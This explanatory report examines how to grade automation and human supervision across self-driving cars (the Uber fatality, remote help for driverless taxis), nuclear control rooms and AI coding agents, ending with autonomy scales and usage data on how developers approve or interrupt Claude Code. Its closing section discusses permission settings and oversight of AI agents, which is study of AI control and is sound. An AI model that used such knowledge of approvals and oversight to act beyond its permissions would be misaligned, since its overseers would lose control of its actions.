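The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

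The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. Unlike the Patriot crew, whose approval was largely nominal, this operator could have had better information than the computer and enough time to use it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

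Uber's failings made the operator's inattention both more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it cut the staff in each car from two to one, leaving a single operator to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber knew that some operators were breaking its phone policy, because it had caught 18 of them in the previous year. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience of that work.

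The NTSB's review of earlier research found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they detect fewer failures when a system seldom fails. Uber's plan therefore depended on one person, working alone for hours, doing something that people do badly. The operator was to blame for watching television, but a company that relies on one person to pay attention should check that they are doing so.

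When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car again and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's safety systems on, retained objects' earlier positions when the software reclassified them, and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of an impact. The cars also drove much slower, at no more than 25 mph.

### What grade was the test car?

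The NTSB concluded that Uber's system was Level 4 in "intent", since Uber had designed it to do all the driving on mapped routes. But a Level 4 system must provide its own fallback, and this prototype relied on its human operator in emergencies. The operator's job was much like that of a Level 2 driver, who supervises throughout. Under the four-grade scheme, the test operation was semi-autonomous, with the operator on the loop.

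For most of the last six seconds, the operator was not supervising the car, although Uber had never decided to let it drive unsupervised. The car was running autonomously in the sense that nobody was watching it, but it lacked the abilities that would have justified leaving it alone. Newman's definition has the same difficulty with an operator who falls asleep.

The best description is therefore that Uber was developing a Level 4 system and testing it under human supervision, but not ensuring that the supervision took place. A single level would leave out the failure to ensure supervision, which mattered most for the pedestrian's safety.

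The crash also illustrates a risk of Level 3, where a person on standby can help only if the system detects a problem early enough for them to act. If Uber had sold this software as a Level 3 system with the same alert timing, the person in the car would have received an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no operator in the car, but their companies employ people who can help remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how often these people intervene. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo called the figures a trade secret. May Mobility argued that companies measure interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead.

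Waymo has published enough to calculate an upper limit on the remote assistance its cars receive per ride and per mile. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Those agents work 11,760 hours a week in total, and the cars complete over 400,000 rides and four million miles in that week. If every agent were always busy, the average ride would receive about 106 seconds of attention, and the average mile about 11 seconds.

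The true figures must be lower, because agents also spend time waiting for requests. This is far less human attention than the Uber test car was supposed to receive. But Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds, so the limit does not show whether a car requests help every mile or every hundred miles. Waymo also says the driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, so counting requests would exaggerate how much help the cars use.

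The companies also differ in what they let remote staff do. The table summarises five of the replies to Markey.

| Company | Usual help | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A tool can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or move the car a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
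| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one that the car proposes | No |
| Aurora, which runs driverless trucks | Give information or advice | No |

Most remote staff therefore advise rather than steer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers a request, the truck can pull off the road. This makes a slow connection less dangerous than in remote driving. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but neither research nor federal rules have set a maximum delay for remote advice.

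Advice can still change what a car does. May Mobility's staff approve some manoeuvres outside the car's normal permitted behaviour, so they are in the loop for those manoeuvres even though they never steer the car.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop signs extended. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these preliminary findings.

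Here the car had stopped correctly, but the person's answer led it to break the law. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car would have behaved better than they did if it had waited.

Markey's report uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, because a car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but wrong advice is harder to reject when the car requested help because its own evidence was unclear. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm an answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus, which would add only a short delay.

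The report's other possible explanations, that the agent lacked a US driving licence or that the connection was slow, are weaker. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

### Is a driverless taxi service semi-autonomous?

Under SAE's definitions, remote advice does not lower a car's level. The system still does the driving and can reach a minimal risk condition alone, so a Waymo car remains at Level 4. Waymo can reasonably describe its driving as "fully autonomous" in this narrower sense.

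The four-grade scheme instead grades a system by whether it completes its task without human intervention. A taxi's task is to take a passenger to a destination. If a car pulls over at a confusing road closure and waits for advice, it has met SAE's requirement for a fallback but has not finished the trip. A ride is autonomous if the car completes it without help, and semi-autonomous if the car uses a human agent's answer. Waymo plans for such help and keeps agents ready around the clock, so its service as a whole is semi-autonomous.

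Another crash shows that a human may still have to act after the car has stopped. A Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Calling the service semi-autonomous does not mean that people secretly drive the cars or that the cars need all the help they receive. Waymo states that its system sometimes requests advice even when it could confidently proceed. Zilberstein's two measures would be more informative than the label. They are how often the car requests help and how long it can wait for an answer before the ride suffers.

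### Rules in 2026

Rules for Level 3 concentrate on the handover to the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without supervision. It first capped their speed at 60 km/h and later allowed up to 130 km/h. The system must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins stopping the car. This is more precise than SAE's "several seconds". At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The United States does not apply the regulation.

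Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also distinguishes between a person who must respond to a request to take over and a passenger who need not. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not liable for how it drives, but becomes responsible again after a handover. For journeys without such a person, the Act provides for licensed operators. The government planned to bring the Act's main provisions into force in 2027.

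China released a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports.

American rules are less uniform. In 2019, NTSB criticised the federal vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for relying on voluntary safety reports. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Companies must now report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can also investigate defects. In December 2025, a month before the Austin car passed the school bus, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after earlier incidents with school buses.

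NHTSA has also granted Zoox an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reports. California also requires training for remote staff. But Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and it wrote to Waymo that only a few state laws require companies to disclose details of it. Markey has urged federal officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

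A disclosure rule could require companies to report how many requests their cars send per thousand miles, how many answers the cars use, how many of those answers are wrong, and how often a car cannot continue without an answer. These figures would not reveal how the software works. The last two would be more useful than the number of requests for judging safety and autonomy.

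## Nuclear plants: grading each task and measuring the operators

SAE's levels divide a handful of driving jobs between a person and a car. The designers of a nuclear plant have to divide many more jobs between operators and machines, from watching a water level to closing a valve, and they call this function allocation. Researchers have also run experiments, some in nuclear control-room simulators, on what happens to operators as machines take over more of the work.

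### Is automation mandatory, and is it achievable?

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. According to the review, function allocation depends on whether complete automation is mandatory, for example to ensure safety, and whether it is achievable.

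Automating an emergency shutdown is usually both mandatory and achievable. Existing plants have automatic controls that shut down, or "trip", the reactor when a measurement reaches a set value. If automating a task is mandatory but not achievable, the designers have to change the plant so that it no longer depends on that task. If automation is achievable but not mandatory, they can weigh its benefits against the job it would leave for the operators. Dickerson and colleagues report that automation is both mandatory and achievable in very few cases, so people and machines share most tasks.

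Labour costs push designers towards automation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research report for the NRC, quotes an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a typical plant's operating and maintenance costs. It also lists the tasks that still need people. Some have such serious consequences that human judgement should be involved, some are too difficult or expensive to automate, and others lack the necessary sensors. People also have to handle events that the designers did not foresee.

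### The Fitts list

The best-known aid to function allocation dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines do well.

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive and routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
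| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of this is out of date. Hardly anyone would now choose a person over a computer to store a large archive, and software recognises many patterns of light and sound. Dickerson and colleagues note that machines rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human.

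Even an up-to-date list would have a more basic weakness, because it compares people and machines one task at a time. Suppose software controls a tank's water level better than any operator, so the designers automate it. This creates a new task that people do badly, since the operator now has to watch the software and take over if a sensor fails. O'Hara and Higgins describe the worst version of this approach, in which designers automate whatever is feasible and affordable and leave operators with an unplanned set of leftover tasks.

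Designers also need data on how well people would perform each task in a plant that doesn't exist yet. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". They believe the warning has proved correct.

In nuclear plants, physical processes perform some of the safety functions, which adds a problem that Fitts had no reason to consider. In a large water-cooled reactor, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises. Some designs also rely on passive safety features, such as water circulated by temperature differences instead of pumps.

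Dickerson and colleagues show how these fit together when a tube breaks in a steam generator, the part of the plant where heat from the reactor boils water. The reactor probably shuts down automatically, and if it doesn't, an operator shuts it down. The operators then follow a procedure to isolate the damaged generator and redirect water to the others. Meanwhile, natural circulation cools the fuel. The operators don't have to control that flow, but they or their software still need to monitor it, because a maintenance worker could have left a valve in the wrong position.

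### Crossing the level with the task

The NRC's guidance on control rooms lists five levels of automation:

- **Manual operation:** operators perform every task.
- **Shared operation:** the machine performs some tasks and operators perform the rest.
- **Operation by consent:** the machine acts when operators direct or approve it.
- **Operation by exception:** the machine runs by itself except in specified situations, and operators must approve critical decisions.
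- **Autonomous operation:** the machine does everything, while operators monitor it and provide backup where possible.

*Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities (Cybersecurity Licensing Activities)* turns this list into a grid. The five levels run across the top and four tasks (observe, orient, decide and act) run down the side. Each cell describes what that level means for that task. The sequence of tasks comes from the military strategist John Boyd and closely matches the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for the NRC but give their personal views.

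Their own example, a security robot that finds an unlocked equipment cabinet, shows why each cell needs a description. "Operation by exception" means something different in almost every row. When observing, the robot hands control to staff once it notices the open door. When deciding, it either leaves the choice to them or sends them a proposal to approve. When acting, it goes ahead unless they intervene. Staff are therefore in the loop for the decision and on the loop for the action, even though both have the same level. Certifying a robot for "operation by exception" would not specify what it does if nobody answers.

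Kim and colleagues also criticise the NRC's list for blurring automation and autonomy. By their definition, an automated system responds to fixed set points or scripts. A fully autonomous system works under significant uncertainty for long periods, compensates for failures and learns from them. It should also be able to consider actions "for which it was not programmed or trained". They therefore class a passive system that shuts down a reactor without human help as automated, not autonomous.

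This is a stricter test than the four-grade scheme, which requires a system to adapt to conditions within a defined scope. It is also hard to use in licensing. An applicant can show that a reactor survives a list of failures, but anything on the list has already been anticipated. A regulator could withhold some test scenarios from the designers, but those would be only a sample of the surprises a plant might meet.

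### A reactor that follows demand but cannot restart itself

Suppose that a small reactor supplies electricity to a remote mining town. It adjusts its power to the town's demand without help, but after a shutdown an operator has to establish the cause and decide whether to restart it. The grid might look like this:

| Task | Following demand | Restarting after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Autonomous: sensors measure demand, power and temperature | Autonomous: sensors record the plant's condition |
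| Orient | Autonomous: software calculates how much power the town needs | Shared: software lists possible causes and an operator identifies the right one |
| Decide | Autonomous: software sets the new power level within fixed limits | Manual: an operator decides whether a restart is safe |
| Act | Autonomous: motors move the control rods | By consent: software runs the start-up sequence after an operator approves it |

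Under the four-grade scheme, the plant is semi-autonomous over any period that includes a restart. In a month without a shutdown, nobody has to intervene, but the plant is still only automated, like a thermostat, if its software follows demand by a fixed rule. The case for calling it autonomous would be stronger if it could work around a failed sensor or a sticking control rod and keep the town supplied.

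Restarts take little time, but the restart column has a large effect on how long the town goes without nuclear power. If the reactor shuts down three times a year and each restart takes eight hours, the town is without nuclear power for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time. With the same reactor and software, the figure is about 2.5% if the only qualified operator has to fly in and each shutdown lasts three days. A shutdown is usually the safe response to a fault, as long as something continues to cool the fuel, but the town needs another source of power until the reactor restarts.

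For the foreseeable future, Kim and colleagues would require human involvement or oversight in every safety-related "decide" and "act" task. The restart meets that condition. Adjusting output to follow demand might not, if changing the reactor's power counts as safety-related. The designers would then have to move its "decide" and "act" cells down to operation by exception, so that an operator could step in. Kim and colleagues presumably don't want people to approve emergency trips, which plants automate partly because operators may be too slow. Their condition would be clearer if it distinguished a fixed safety response from a decision the software makes on its own.

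Each cell also has a security risk. An operator who approves a restart from another city needs a communications link, which an attacker could try to use. Kim and colleagues suggest that a plant could lower the level of autonomy for some tasks in response to such risks, as well as protect the equipment.

### Reactors without operators on site

Companies have proposed reactors much like the one in the example. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a Sandia National Laboratories report for the NRC, describes designs with few or no staff on site. In some, operators monitor the reactor remotely or supervise several reactors at once. Because passive safety should keep a microreactor in a safe state, its people and software may serve mainly as a second check.

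In 2026 the NRC was moving towards allowing this. Its new optional licensing framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The summary site PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that the final version permits reduced staffing and allows for the possibility of remote operation. The draft that Dickerson and colleagues describe would also have required applicants to show how they divide safety functions between people and machines, and among active systems, passive features and the reactor's inherent characteristics.

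Two days later, the Federal Register published a second proposal, Part 57, as the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). It is meant to license many small reactors quickly, with a decision on an operating licence possible within 6 to 12 months. Power Magazine reports that it "opens the door to remote and autonomous operation" and could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains that the NRC asked for public comments on remote and autonomous operation, so the agency had not settled its view.

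An executive order required a final rule by 23 November 2026. Part 57 was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order. The final text of Part 57 may differ from the proposal. The NRC also has little experience with microreactors. *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era* (Society of Environmental Journalists) reported that no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the NRC proposed Part 57.

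The grid for a single reactor doesn't show how many operators a fleet needs. Suppose one operator oversees ten reactors like the one in the mining town. If the fleet needs thirty restarts a year, at eight hours each, the operator spends 240 hours on them, which is an easy workload. But if a software fault trips all ten reactors at once, the operator has 80 hours of work, and the last town waits 72 hours before anyone starts on its reactor. An applicant should therefore have to plan staffing for shared failures as well as for the average year.

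### What experiments found when automation worked and when it failed

Automating more tasks changes how well people do the rest. The most cited evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

The degree of automation rises if a machine does more of a function or takes on a later one. For example, a system that diagnoses a fault and selects a remedy has a higher degree than one that only diagnoses it. But some systems cannot be clearly ranked this way, such as one that gives a complete diagnosis and one that gives a rough diagnosis and a tentative remedy. None of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison.

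For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one ranking follows another. In its simplest form, ignoring ties, it is:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here, *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated system scored higher, and *D* is the number in which it scored lower. A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means it always went with a lower one.

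| What the experiments measured | Average tau | Result with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation worked | 0.51 | Better |
| Other tasks while automation worked | 0.29 | Better |
| Main task after automation failed | −0.34 | Worse |
| Other tasks after automation failed | 0 | No consistent change |
| Workload that participants reported | −0.24 | Lower, but not statistically significant |
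| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | Worse |

By the simple formula for tau, 0.51 means more automation helped in about three comparisons for every one in which it hurt, and −0.34 means it hurt in about two for every one in which it helped. In the failure tests, the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. The researchers compare the pattern to felling trees ("the higher they are, the farther they fall") because people tended to do worse after a failure when more of the task had been automated.

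The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Software that explains why an alarm has sounded therefore carries less of this risk than software that also chooses which valve to close, because an operator who chooses the valve must still think about the state of the plant.

Tau measures the consistency of an effect, not its size, so the table does not show whether operators took two seconds longer to recover or two minutes. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as ties, so a real effect that a small experiment failed to detect could be recorded as zero. The result for awareness is also fragile, because it barely passed the usual 5% significance threshold and some experiments inferred awareness from people's mistakes instead of measuring it directly.

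Even if the pattern is real, more automation can still be the better choice. Suppose that a plant has 1,000 routine tasks and two automation failures in a year. With little automation, operators get 2% of the routine tasks wrong and mishandle 20% of the failures. With more automation, the figures are 0.5% and 50%. The second design prevents 15 routine errors a year but adds 0.6 mishandled failures, so it is better unless a mishandled failure does more than 25 times as much harm as a routine error. These figures are invented, but in a nuclear plant a mishandled failure could easily be that much more harmful, so a designer needs to know how severe the failures would be as well as how often they happen.

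### Do the results apply to licensed operators?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these experiments can guide control room design. Only four of the 18 tested people other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Many of the others used laboratory tasks that a student could learn in a few hours. Nuclear operators train for far longer and work in crews on a plant whose systems affect one another.

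They compare those four experiments with their own, in which licensed operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a nuclear control room. Their experiment tested four levels of automation for the plant's procedures. Higher levels made no consistent difference to performance or workload, so tau was 0 for both. Awareness of the situation improved with higher levels (tau of 1), and the level of automation explained a large share of the variation in awareness (partial eta-squared of 0.30). The meta-analysis would have predicted better performance and worse awareness.

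The results of the other four experiments also conflict. Higher automation was associated with better routine performance for airline pilots but worse for military personnel working outside their expertise. It made no difference for air traffic controllers or for the military personnel in the remaining experiment.

This is good evidence against a universal rule that automation makes operators less aware. Procedure automation may even help, perhaps because it shows a crew which steps are complete. But the evidence about what happens when automation fails is much weaker. In Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison, only the experiment with air traffic controllers includes a result for people who had to resume the main task by hand, and it found no effect. The nuclear experiment has no such result, so it cannot show that licensed operators would recover equally well from a breakdown at every level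 of automation. The meta-analysis cites the airline pilots' experiment as one in which performance suffered when the automation failed.

The dispute began with a response to David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who accepts that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results. Kaber wants more detailed models and more realistic experiments, and is reluctant to discard the levels before designers have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning think the concept itself is at fault, and reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a poor prediction, especially in safety-critical work.

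Jamieson and Skraaning's practical examples support part of this case. Several airlines wrote policies around a simple ladder of automation levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form a ladder. When Jamieson and Skraaning were designing a highly automated nuclear plant, they found no useful answer in research on levels to whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, or whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it.

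Levels can still be useful for recording who does what, even if they predict human performance poorly. The table for the mining town's reactor shows which tasks need an operator, though it cannot predict how well the operator will perform them. Whether it identifies those tasks correctly does not depend on how Kaber's dispute is resolved.

Better predictions would need more data, but few licensed operators are available for experiments. Dickerson and colleagues see promise in using simplified simulators to test large numbers of non-experts on tasks that depend on skills and rules. If experts and beginners perform those tasks in the same way, the beginners' results should apply to licensed operators. Designers could then compare routine workloads cheaply. The method is less promising for major failures, where operators may have to diagnose the problem without a rule to follow, and where experts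 and beginners probably differ most.

### The hardest work with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation might produce this problem. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But the automation now does the work that used to keep them in practice, so when they take over, they face an unusual situation with skills that have declined.

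Making the automation more reliable can worsen this. Suppose six operators share the mining town's three restarts a year, so each performs one every two years on average. If better software reduces restarts to one every two years, each operator performs one every 12 years on average. The town has fewer shutdowns, but the operator who handles a restart may never have done one outside a simulator.

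O'Hara and Higgins use the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 to show that the problem persists. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude in turbulence. They lost control and all 228 people on board died. The accident report concluded that the crew probably never understood they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and encouraged them to let pilots practise flying by hand.

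We cannot tell from a single accident how much the automation contributed. An aircraft without an autopilot would also have been hard to fly in those conditions, and tired pilots make mistakes with or without automation. But the case closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the automation handed over the task just when it had become most difficult.

Training is the obvious remedy. Dickerson and colleagues describe how US airport security mixes practice items with real ones so that baggage screeners stay alert to threats they almost never see. Staff of the US Missile Defense Agency train on an identical copy of a system they may never have to use. Nuclear operators could similarly practise restarts in a simulator. The exercises should also include misleading readings, since trainees who are always rewarded for acting quickly can learn the wrong habit, as the Patriot crews did. However,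 instructors can only rehearse failures they have thought of.

Bainbridge's argument also affects how a plant should calculate its savings from automation. A company that replaces ten operators with two has to spend more on training each operator, because the remaining two get less practice at work and face harder problems. If it cuts the training budget along with the staff, some of the saving comes from accepting a greater risk.

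### Changing the grade during operation

Another remedy is to change the grade while the plant is running. In adaptive automation, the machine takes over more tasks when operators are overloaded or begin to make mistakes, for example, and returns them later.

During the steam generator emergency, for instance, software could take over the routine valve operations while the operators decided how to bring the plant to a safe state. On a quiet night, it could hand some control tasks back so that the operators stayed alert and kept their skills. A fixed division of tasks cannot do both, because the amount of work that keeps operators alert on a quiet night could overwhelm them in an emergency.

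Designers have to choose what triggers the change:

- **Performance:** the machine takes over when people slow down or make errors.
- **Physical signs:** it uses measurements of the operator's body, such as heart or brain activity, to estimate workload.
- **Events:** it takes over when the number or rate of tasks passes a limit.
- **A human decision:** the operator chooses when to hand over a task or take it back.

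Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly experiment that used the first method. If the worker slowed down or made too many errors, the robot took on more of the work until the worker's performance improved. This helps when the worker is temporarily overloaded. But if the worker is slow from lack of practice, it would take away the practice they need, which is the same problem Bainbridge described.

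O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. Limited research suggests that it also helps them notice failures and recover. It works better when the machine follows the etiquette of a human crew, for example in how it interrupts people. An unannounced change would be dangerous because two parties could each assume the other had control. O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2013 airliner crash in San Francisco, where nobody was controlling the plane's speed because the pilots believed the automatic throttle was doing so, when it was in a mode that did not control speed.

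In the review by Dickerson and colleagues, 111 of 123 works discussed how to keep people in the loop, and all 111 favoured changing the allocation during operation over fixing it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who write about adaptive systems tend to expect them to work. Most of the works favoured letting a person trigger the change, to avoid surprises. They also favoured moderate automation, in which the machine acts after approval or allows time for a veto. These two options are steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the recommendation includes both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control.

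If the operator has to trigger every change, someone who is overloaded must notice the overload and stop to delegate. The crew of Flight 447 did not even recognise what had failed. An automatic trigger avoids that delay but might take a task away just as the operator is about to solve the problem. A sensible compromise would be for the software to offer help, then take over after a short, announced delay unless the operator refuses.

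In an adaptive plant, the grade of even a single task can change. A buyer would need to know which grades the task can move between, what triggers each change and how long a handover takes. A regulator would need to test those changes. Dickerson and colleagues report that an evaluation of the NRC's guidance found it adequate for reviewing how operators monitor adaptive automation and detect its failures, but inadequate for reviewing what triggers a change. An NRC reviewer could therefore check whether operators can see that the software has taken over a valve, but would have little guidance on whether it took over at the right time.

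## AI agents: approvals, permissions and actual conduct

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by using software tools to search the web, edit files, run commands or send messages. The user can often change how work is divided with the agent during a job by choosing a different permission setting. In an adaptive nuclear plant, by contrast, the designers decide what will make the software take over a task or hand it back.

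Suppose an online bookshop charges for delivery twice whenever a customer pays with a gift voucher, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent might work as follows:

1. It plans the job and searches the shop's code for the part that calculates delivery.
2. It finds the duplicated charge and edits the file.
3. It runs the shop's automated tests. One fails, because an order paid entirely by voucher now has a negative total.
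4. It looks for the cause, changes the code again and reruns the tests.
5. When they all pass, it reports what it has changed.

Nobody told the agent about the negative total in advance. It adapts to the failed test, so it does more than fixed automation.

### One repair under four arrangements

The developer could use the same model for this repair in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What the developer does | The developer's position |
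|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Suggests a change in a chat window | Edits the code, runs the tests and publishes the repair | In the loop |
| Approval of each command | Proposes every edit and command, and carries out the approved ones | Approves or refuses each one | In the loop |
| Work within set permissions | Edits the shop's code and runs tests freely, but asks before doing anything else | Answers requests, and may watch and interrupt | On the loop for permitted actions if watching, in the loop for the rest |
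| Result only | Does the whole job | Reads the finished change | Out of the loop |

If the agent only gives advice, the developer decides and acts, so the arrangement gets the lowest of the four grades. An agent that needs approval for each command is semi-autonomous. An agent with set permissions is semi-autonomous if it has to ask for something, such as access to the payment system, but it may finish a simple repair without asking.

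The grade of the last arrangement depends on how the developer describes the task. If the task is to prepare a repair, the developer reviews the work after operation, so the agent is autonomous. If the task is to repair the live website, the agent is semi-autonomous, because the developer must read the change during operation before it goes live.

### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role they leave to the user, and defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without the user's involvement. The last column applies the paper's five levels to the bookshop.

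| Level | The user's role | How the repair might go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer plans the repair and calls on the agent for help, for example to find the delivery code |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work; the developer writes a test while the agent edits, and can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks whether a voucher should cover delivery |
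| 4 | Approver | The agent decides that it should, and contacts the developer only to get a missing password or confirm a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the developer can read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues call the user of a Level 4 agent an "approver", by which they mean someone whom the agent seldom contacts. An agent that needs a developer's approval for every command fits Level 1 much better, despite the name of Level 4. A company that advertised its agent as "human-approved" could therefore mean either that the agent seldom contacts its user or that it cannot run anything without approval.

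Level 5 is also narrower than the bookshop's result-only arrangement. The user at Level 5 is an observer whose only control is an emergency off switch, whereas most developers who ignore a coding agent could still interrupt it and give it new instructions. Like SAE's levels for cars, the scale is based on what the designer expects of the user, so an agent's level doesn't rise when a developer stops watching it.

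Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy but low agency. For the bookshop's owner, the agent's tools may matter more than its level of autonomy. An agent that can only read the delivery code can do little harm even if it never asks a question, while one that can issue refunds could do a lot of harm between questions.

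They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, but their proposed test mixes the two. Testers first run the agent without a user, then gradually add help until it completes enough tasks to pass a threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that completes 85% of its tasks alone and 95% with a few approvals would be at Level 5 with a threshold of 80%, but at Level 4 with a threshold of 90%, even though its design is the same. The test would be useful for finding out how much help an agent needs, but a regulator who wants to know how much control its users have should inspect the controls.

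*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts scales for agents by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels, based on who starts a task, divides it up, carries it out and changes how people and AI work together. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale by Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

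That default is reasonable, but an agent's level alone is a poor guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent that does it without approval.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times each turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

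The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, so this trend describes the most ambitious uses, not typical ones. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can finish the same work sooner.

The increase was smooth. If it had depended only on what the models could do, it should have jumped with each new model. This supports the view that autonomy can change separately from capability, for instance as people come to trust the tool and give it larger jobs.

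Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the first change may come from people learning where to change that setting. In the second row, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from one in 20 to about one in 11.

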